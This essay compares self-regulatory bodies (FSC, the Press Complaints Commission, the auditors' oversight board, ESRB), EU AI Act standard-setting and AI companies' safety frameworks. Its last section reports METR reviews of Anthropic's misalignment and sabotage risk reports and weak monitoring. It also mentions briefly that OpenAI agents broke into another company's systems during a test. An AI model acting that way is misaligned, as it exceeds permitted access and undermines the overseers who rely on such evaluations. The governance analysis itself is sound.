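The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, held its founding assembly in 1993. Suppose its label adds $5 to the price of a cubic metre of wood. A careful forestry firm that can meet the standard for $3 will join, but a firm that would have to spend $12 won't. To attract the second firm, the FSC must either persuade buyers to pay more or relax the standard. Campaigners put pressure on buyers by protesting at shops, and in 1999 the American chain Home Depot promised to favour certified wood. But the timber industry had begun setting up rival labels, which gave firms an alternative if the FSC's standard was too demanding.

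The FSC's later disputes suggest it never fully reached the last phase. Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018 because it thought the label no longer reliably protected forests where governments were weak. Two years later the investigative group Earthsight reported that IKEA had sold FSC-labelled chairs made from illegally felled Ukrainian beech. In 2022 FSC members voted to admit some plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020, provided the companies responsible made up for the damage. The FSC had previously excluded nearly all of these plantations.

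The 2022 vote partly supports Bernstein and Cashore, because timber companies and campaigners fought over a basic rule inside the FSC instead of walking out. However, a company that stays after losing a vote may respect the process or may only need the label. Greenpeace's departure shows that a scheme can lose acceptance it has won.

The FSC has tried to reassure outsiders by accepting supervision from the ISEAL Alliance. Scott's *Regulatory Capitalism, Accountability and Democracy* describes how ISEAL requires certification schemes to report on their performance and have the reports audited. But the FSC helped found ISEAL, so someone who distrusts certifiers in general may not be reassured.

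### The Press Complaints Commission

British newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991, after a government committee gave them a last chance to regulate themselves. Most of its commissioners came from outside the press. But an industry board raised its money and appointed its chair, and serving editors wrote its code. It couldn't fine a newspaper or demand documents.

The PCC was good at settling individual complaints but much worse at investigating newspapers. The Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness* records that the PCC quickly stopped photographers from pursuing the young twins of Gerry McCann, whose daughter Madeleine had disappeared.

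In January 2007 a court jailed a *News of the World* reporter, Clive Goodman, and a private investigator, Glenn Mulcaire, for intercepting voicemail messages. The judge mentioned that Mulcaire had dealt with others at the paper too. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) sent questions to the new editor, Colin Myler, who had just arrived from New York. It didn't question his predecessor, Andy Coulson, because it considered him outside its jurisdiction once he had resigned. In May it reported finding no evidence that anyone else at the paper had known about the hacking. The PCC's chair later told the head of the industry's funding board that the report had succeeded in "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall".

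In July 2009 the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World*'s owner had secretly paid large sums to settle hacking claims. By then there was also an email marked "for Neville" with transcripts of hacked messages. The PCC wrote to Myler again, didn't ask for documents, and accepted that there had been only one rogue reporter. Its report that November added that the *Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing".

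In July 2011 the *Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a missing schoolgirl who had been murdered. The PCC withdrew its 2009 report within days, and Prime Minister David Cameron said the PCC had failed. He had relied partly on its reports when he hired Coulson.

Lord Justice Leveson, who led the public inquiry that followed, concluded that the PCC's reports had given policymakers and the public "false comfort". He accepted that the PCC had no power to compel evidence. But it could have asked for documents and publicised any refusal, or admitted that it wasn't equipped to investigate. Its chair in 2009, Peta Buscombe, told him that people would have called the PCC useless if it had done nothing. Leveson was unconvinced, because politicians had mistaken its reports for the findings of a competent regulator.

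### Why most national papers refused the recognised system

Leveson recommended that the press continue to regulate itself, with an independent body checking whether its regulator met published criteria. A royal charter created this body, the Press Recognition Panel. Parliament also passed a law under which publishers outside the system might have to pay their opponents' legal costs even when they won in court. Ministers never brought this law into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

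Most national newspapers instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014 and has not sought recognition. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handle complaints themselves. The only recognised regulator, Impress, has mostly small members. According to the law firm Wiggin, its main funder got its money from a trust set up by Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. This funding made it easy for newspapers to dismiss Impress as their enemies' project.

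IPSO argues that any statutory backing could lead to the licensing of newspapers, according to *Press regulation*. Politicians can amend the royal charter if two-thirds of each house of Parliament agrees, and one MP warned that majorities of that size are not as rare as they sound (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 4th December 2013*, 2013). The worry is reasonable because newspapers are supposed to scrutinise politicians, but the panel assesses regulators and has no say over articles. Street, Harker and Cross, in *Why Have the Leveson Inquiry's Recommendations not Been Implemented in Full?*, give more weight to the press's power to resist change and intimidate politicians.

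IPSO and its critics draw opposite conclusions from its 2025 figures. According to the *IPSO Annual Report*, it received 6,534 complaints and enquiries, investigated 555, and resolved over two-thirds of those in the public's favour. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026) emphasises that IPSO upheld only 53. That is under 1 per cent of everything it received but nearly 10 per cent of the number it investigated. Neither percentage means much unless we know how many complaints deserved to succeed.

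The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation. The panel has an interest in saying so, because its own system needs members. But IPSO has had these powers, which the PCC lacked, for twelve years, and it seems unlikely that no publisher gave it cause to use them in that time.

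### The auditors' overseer

American accountants set up their own oversight system in 1977 to head off legislation. Accounting firms reviewed one another's work every three years, and a Public Oversight Board supervised the reviews. The board relied on the profession for money. Investment Executive's *SEC proposes new board to oversee auditors* notes that the board couldn't bar a firm. In 2000 the profession's representatives refused to pay for special reviews of whether auditors held forbidden investments in their clients.

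The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while selling Enron consulting services, and its staff had shredded documents. A few weeks after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, which Deloitte, another large firm, had carried out.

On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new body to oversee the accounting profession. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the Public Oversight Board complained that he had not consulted it, though he had evidently consulted the largest accounting firms. Three days after the proposal, the board voted to dissolve itself. Its chairman, Bowsher (2002), wrote to Pitt that it could not oversee the profession effectively and that "it would mislead the public to seem to do so". The PCC could have said the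 same about its oversight of the press in 2009.

The GAO concluded that the self-regulatory system was "broken", and that the SEC's supervision of it had not worked either. After an even larger fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom was revealed in June, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that inspects auditors, sets their standards and can fine them. Public companies and brokers must fund it, accountants can hold only two of its five seats, and the SEC supervises it.

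The PCAOB has since lost that near-unanimous support. Accounting firms objected to stricter standards and record fines under Erica Williams, who chaired the board until 2025. That year, House Republicans voted to close it and give its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that the SEC already controlled the board and that a merger would be more efficient. Williams replied that it would disrupt audits just as the risk of fraud was rising, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). The plan failed because the Senate's procedural adviser ruled that its savings were too indirect for a budget bill, Kim (2026) explains in *The Economic Risks of Dismantling the PCAOB*.

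The PCAOB has since become less demanding in some respects. It proposed to stop requiring the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 it planned to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it still uses its powers, and in November it revoked the registrations of 97 audit firms, its largest mass revocation (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*).

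### A ratings board that kept its job

In December 1993 American senators held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. They then introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission unless the industry produced a credible rating system of its own. The industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, and Congress dropped the bill.

To get a rating for a boxed game, a publisher describes the game's contents to the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) and sends footage of the most extreme scenes. Raters without ties to the industry then recommend an age category. The ESRB can fine publishers that hide content. No federal law requires a rating, but console makers insist on one, and most large shops won't stock unrated games.

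To test whether shops respected the ratings, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent children aged 13 to 16 to buy games rated for ages 17 and over.

| Year of FTC report | Children who managed to buy the game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2013 | 13% |

In the 2013 test, 24 per cent of children got into restricted films at the cinema and 47 per cent bought albums with explicit-content labels. The tests don't prove that the ESRB caused the improvement, since shops were also worried about new state laws. They also didn't cover whether the ratings were right or how well the system works for downloads.

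The ESRB had its own scandal in 2005, when players found a way to unlock a sex scene in the files of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The publisher had not told the raters about the scene, and within weeks the ESRB changed the rating to adults only and big retailers removed the game from sale. The ESRB also began requiring publishers to disclose content that players could unlock.

In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The majority cited the FTC's results as evidence that the voluntary system already did much to keep children from buying such games. But it based its decision on free speech, which suggests that the ESRB also survived because the government had limited power to replace it.

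### How acceptance collapses

The British and American failures followed a similar sequence. A scandal drew public attention, evidence showed that the body had missed the problem or could not have found it, outsiders investigated, and politicians demanded a replacement. FINRA's predecessor went through much the same process but survived because it was reformed.

| | PCC | Public Oversight Board | ESRB |
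|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Hacking of a murdered girl's phone | Enron's collapse | Hidden sex scene |
| What the body knew | It had seen signs of wider hacking but accepted the paper's denials | Its peer-review system had passed Enron's auditor | The publisher had not disclosed the scene |
| Outside inquiry | Leveson | Congress and the GAO | FTC investigation of the publisher |
| Outcome | IPSO replaced it | It dissolved itself and Congress created the PCAOB | It changed the rating and tightened its rules |

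Industry funding can't be the whole explanation, because the games industry pays for the ESRB too. Being able to check what members say seems to matter more. Anyone can examine a game after its release, as the players who found the hidden scene did, whereas the PCC had to take an editor's word about what happened in a newsroom. The ESRB could also rely on shops to make its decision expensive for the publisher. The FTC measured the system's results, so the industry could cite independent evidence.

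The PCC's reassuring reports delayed its collapse by reducing the pressure for reform for about four years, but they also gave its critics written proof that it had been wrong. The Public Oversight Board did not survive either, even though it admitted weakness, but its candor avoided giving the public more false reassurance.

These comparisons rest on very few cases, and the ESRB had the easiest task. An age label costs a publisher little and may help sell games to parents, while a newspaper that stops running intrusive stories may lose readers to a competitor that still runs them.

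### Whether statutory replacements do better

Defenders of self-regulation can fairly object that public regulators fail too, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The PCAOB also began badly. Its first chair, William Webster, resigned within weeks of his appointment in 2002, after reports that he had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002) called for changes to how the SEC chose the board's members. Later, PCAOB employees leaked confidential lists of planned inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, which paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

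Despite such scandals, there is better evidence for PCAOB inspections than there ever was for the old system of peer review. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors were more likely to warn that a client might fail if their countries allowed the inspections. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways that explain the result.

A statute stops members of a self-regulatory body from leaving or withholding money. In January 2011 the owner of the *Daily Express* stopped paying its share of the Press Complaints Commission's costs, and the commission could no longer handle complaints about the owner's papers. An American auditor of public companies can't escape the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in this way, but the board depends on politicians instead. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, and the House nearly succeeded in abolishing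 the board in 2025.

Political control is probably acceptable in the supervision of auditors, whose main job is to check companies, but it is harder to accept for newspapers, which report on the politicians who would have that control. Leveson's recognised system was meant to avoid control by either the government or the industry. Most major publishers have stayed out of it, so nobody knows whether it would have restrained a paper like the *News of the World*.

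## Private standards with legal force under the EU AI Act

Congress lost patience with the American auditors' self-regulator and replaced it with a public body. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead relies on private rule-makers and gives their rules legal effect. Many of its duties fall on companies that sell *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

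### From a vague requirement to a precise standard

Suppose a small company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, the software must be appropriately accurate, people must be able to oversee it, and the company must examine its data for bias. These are *essential requirements*, which set goals without specifying how to measure them. The EU has written many of its product laws this way since 1985, leaving the technical details to standards.

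In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how it gets those standards. It first sends a request to a recognised standards organisation. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are Europe's national standards organisations. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, draft the text. Anyone can then comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and the national organisations vote on it. Finally, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

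Once cited, the text becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect. Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must assume that the company's product meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

Article 41 lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself if, for example, CEN and CENELEC refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver standards that do too little to protect fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A company that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

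### Why a voluntary standard is hard to refuse

Harmonised standards are voluntary, like the IETF's, but ignoring one can be expensive. Suppose the company with the hiring software can follow the standard for €200,000. Proving in its own way that it meets the Act would cost €150,000, but its lawyers see a 5 per cent chance that an authority will reject the proof, at a cost of €3 million. The expected cost of going its own way is

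€150,000 + 0.05 × €3,000,000 = €300,000

The company will therefore follow the standard even if its engineers have a cheaper method that they think is better. For some products, the Act gives companies a further reason to follow the standard. A company that makes face-recognition systems can assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards, but otherwise it must bring in an outside assessor.

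A company may follow a harmonised standard only because it wants legal protection, so adoption is weaker evidence of acceptance than it is for an internet standard. Job applicants, who have the most to lose from bad hiring software, don't choose the standard.

The standard may also settle moral questions. Suppose the software screens 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men, and wrongly rejects 120 of the women and 100 of the men. If the standard limits this gap, JTC 21 has decided how much unequal treatment the law will normally allow, and if it doesn't, the company decides.

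Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, expect companies to keep much of this discretion. They report that the standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods but does not set how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. Most companies also assess their own compliance, and they first have to work out whether their system counts as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI.

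In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making, because companies would find it cheaper and safer to follow a standard than to interpret the Act themselves. They doubted that such bodies were suited to making choices about fundamental rights. Consumer groups and trade unions could take part but had no vote on the final text, and the European Parliament had no binding veto.

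The final Act partly addresses this criticism because Article 41 lets the Commission intervene when standards neglect fundamental rights. The Parliament and national governments can also formally object to a standard, but the Commission decides whether to restrict or withdraw it. JTC 21 therefore has a better claim to democratic authorisation than the IETF, but the chain of delegation from voters to its experts is so long that voters have very little influence over how many women are wrongly rejected.

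### Two rulings that made standards part of EU law

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private body, because such standards form part of EU law. The Court noted that the Commission requests these standards, monitors their development and publishes references to them. The case began after James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, used crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The builder sued the supplier. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the text.

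The Commission has been uneasy about what this implies. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that it was not responsible for the content CEN and CENELEC produce or for how they produce it (European Commission, 2025). The group complained to the Ombudsman, who asked the Commission how that statement fitted the ruling. The Commission then accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content was up to the standards bodies.

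The Commission monitors the standards as they are drafted. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, where they can speak but not vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as proof of meeting the Act's rules on quality management, because it found that the standard and the Act understood "risk" in fundamentally different ways. Managing the risks to a company's own business does not necessarily prevent its software from harming other people.

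The second ruling was about public access to the standards. Standards bodies earn money by selling copies, so people often had to pay to read rules with legal effect. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards body, and the EU's lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled both. It held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards because they are part of EU law.

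Anyone can now request a harmonised standard from the Commission instead of buying it. But the Court did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted, so the ruling does not create a general right to republish them. The ruling also helps only after drafting is over. According to the Commission, drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and it must refuse to release them if that would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Ombudsman was less sure, and noted in a letter published as European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

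### Who writes the AI standards

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 per cent of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe the membership as largely drawn from industry. They say academics and civil society groups are allowed to take part, but often lack the money or don't know they can.

The Commission cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to its experts in March 2025. In the results, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. The two counts may differ because they classify people differently. For example, a self-employed consultant could call himself independent in a questionnaire, while a campaigner would list him under consultancies. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer.

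Outsiders can't settle the matter because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform, which lists the national organisation that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Even the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates to open up the process, says that current projects are confidential.

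Groups outside big business have some influence. An organisation for small firms leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU also subsidises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The consumer organisation has received an average of €1.37 million a year to cover its work on every kind of standard, while a large technology company can pay several engineers to work on AI standards alone.

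The Commission defends industry's role mainly on grounds of expertise. Turning a legal requirement into a technical test takes specialists, many of whom work for companies, and companies are the main users of the result. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, AI companies could not take part. The expertise argument is good on technical matters, such as how to test whether a system still works when its data are poor. It is much weaker on how large a gap in a system's results between men and women is acceptable, because an engineer who sells the software has no special knowledge of that question and has an interest in the answer.

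The need for expertise also doesn't explain the secrecy, since JTC 21 could publish who employs its experts without excluding anyone. Anyone can see in the IETF's archives who argued for what, and its engineers still take part. The Commission replied that it would have to assess how disclosure affects CEN and CENELEC's business model. Free copies of the standards could reduce sales, but it's hard to see how a list of employers would.

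In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken real steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open.

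### Late standards and a delayed law

Defenders of private standards also say they are faster to produce than legislation. The AI Act took more than three years, but JTC 21 hasn't been quick either.

| Date | What happened, or is due to happen |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| June 2026 | The Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delays the high-risk rules |
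| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first harmonised standard for the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in products such as lifts (originally August 2027) |

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the same subject as the international standard that the Commission rejected. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October, about eighteen months after the original deadline, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A company can therefore use EN 18286 to organise its compliance work, but it still needs other standards to show that a hiring system is accurate or free of unacceptable bias. Gardhouse and colleagues expected the remaining standards for high-risk systems by the end of 2026.

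The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, delayed the high-risk rules, which companies would otherwise have had to obey from August 2026 with no harmonised standards to follow. The amendments cite the late standards as a reason for the delay. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the Act's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls them more cosmetic than real, because they postpone the rules without fixing a law that she thinks demands too much of high-risk systems.

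The Commission first proposed applying the rules soon after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the new dates. Under that plan, companies on JTC 21 that wanted to postpone the law could have gained by working slowly. The fixed dates in the final text remove most of that incentive. Still, companies have now seen that late standards can delay the law. Job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for protection. There is no public evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled deliberately. Experts from many countries had to agree on an unfamiliar subject, which takes time even when everyone wants to finish.

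The Commission could have put pressure on the committee by threatening to write common specifications itself under Article 41. But in February 2026, ten months after the original deadline, it left that threat with little force by saying that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to write them. It said it might issue guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

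### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, late in the negotiations over the Act. The rules were due to apply from August 2025, too soon for formal standards to be ready, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and more than a thousand people and organisations from industry, universities and civil society took part. The drafting took nine months and ended in July 2025, and the Commission published several drafts for comment during that time. JTC 21 had a harder job, since its standards must support precise tests, but the code's example suggests that confidential drafting was not the only option.

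The Act gives companies that make the models a leading role in drafting the Code and other groups a supporting one. Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that leading American companies had privileged access near the end of the drafting and too much influence over the final text. They cite an article that one of them, Amin Oueslati, co-wrote with Paul Nemitz, so the two accounts are not independent.

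The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*. A company that makes such a model must write a framework for managing severe risks, such as people losing control of the model. Before or around release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. It must also assign responsibility for these risks within the company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) lists four required roles, including overseeing risks and checking independently that controls work.

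Many of the Code's provisions require only measures that are "appropriate" or match the state of the art, and leave the company to justify its choice. This makes the Code easier to keep up to date but harder to enforce. More than a year after the Code came out, the Commission published a report on how to interpret a single commitment, which suggests that companies needed help with it.

By 2026, 24 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first complaint is surprising, because the Code exists largely to tell companies what the Act's vague duties mean. The second is more serious, because if the drafters did add duties that the Act doesn't contain,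 they exceeded their mandate, much as the FDA did when it tried to regulate cigarettes. But Meta must still comply with the Act, and if the Commission ever holds it to an extra duty, Meta can challenge that duty in court.

Signing the Code gives companies less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, because it creates no presumption that they comply. They can still use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists. The Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more certainty. It says it will focus on whether they keep their commitments, and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information.

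These advantages meant little until the Commission could fine model makers, a power it has had since enforcement began on 2 August (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, even though both signed the Code. If signatories have to answer as many questions as Meta, which did not sign, other companies will have little reason to sign a future version.

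## AI companies as makers of their own rules

Several AI companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks before the EU's Code of Practice called for them. In these frameworks, a company makes promises about its own conduct, such as not releasing a model until certain safeguards are in place. Anyone may make a promise, so the main issue is whether the company keeps it. AI companies also make rules for the people who use their models, and people can also question a company's right to make those rules.

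### From White House pledges to safety frameworks

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous flaws, to protect their models' weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and to research risks to society. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer.

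*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word from the text, including one on advancing AI safety research. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The average score was just over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

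These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company gets a 0 if it guards its model weights well but publishes nothing, and may get a 1 for publishing a good policy that it ignores. Companies also have a good reason to keep their defences secret, since the details could help thieves. Still, two years after the first pledges, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

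At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, many of them the same ones, went further. They promised to publish, by February 2025, the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

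The companies that made commitments at Seoul did not appoint anyone to decide whether they had kept them. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 before publishing a safety report on it, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and the dispute went no further.

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The wording implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

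The promise was weaker than it sounded because, according to Williams and Freund, the original policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's published version history (2026) also shows that in May 2025, the month the company first applied its third tier of safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard for that tier no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

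In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The policy's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also acted slowly, and a single company could not achieve the strongest forms of security.

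Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace. Suppose four companies each add 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 4. One of them pauses, and its customers and investors move to the other three. If each rival then speeds up and adds 1.5 points, the total rises to 4.5. If each adds only 1.2, the total falls to 3.6. The pause raises the total risk only if the risk from the rivals grows by more than a third. Nobody has measured how rivals would respond, and the calculation doesn't include the chance that a pause would push governments to act, which Williams and Freund think it could have done.

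Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It will not commit to being the only developer that follows the recommendations, but it has committed to some of them on the condition that other developers do the same. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward those goals.

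Some thresholds in the new policy are fairly precise. One applies if AI doubles the rate of AI progress. If a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But Anthropic decides whether the doubling has happened and whether automated research plausibly caused it. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive by removing most of the consequences.

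Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also reacted badly at first, but came to think that an honest account of the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They note that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

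Because of the escape clause, Anthropic probably didn't break the letter of its policy. But Anthropic had written the footnote that made the headline promise conditional and had not corrected the many people who relied on that promise, so they now have good reason to read the footnotes of the next version.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, review its own assessments since it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

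Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its misuse filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the misalignment estimate in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models could not yet do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic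 left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the models' limited abilities are the main protection, METR's agreement is little evidence that the risk will stay low with the next, more capable model.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access to internal data for two further reviews in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In the other review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence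 that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason and an obvious commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

Confidence in companies' ability to police themselves had already fallen in July, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that the evaluator METR was too small and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Ties like these might require an accountant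 to refuse an audit.

METR later published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which partly answers this complaint. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. METR can only publish, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to stop doing something. The board that oversaw American auditors before the Enron scandal was similarly weak.

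Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026, it has also been able to request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

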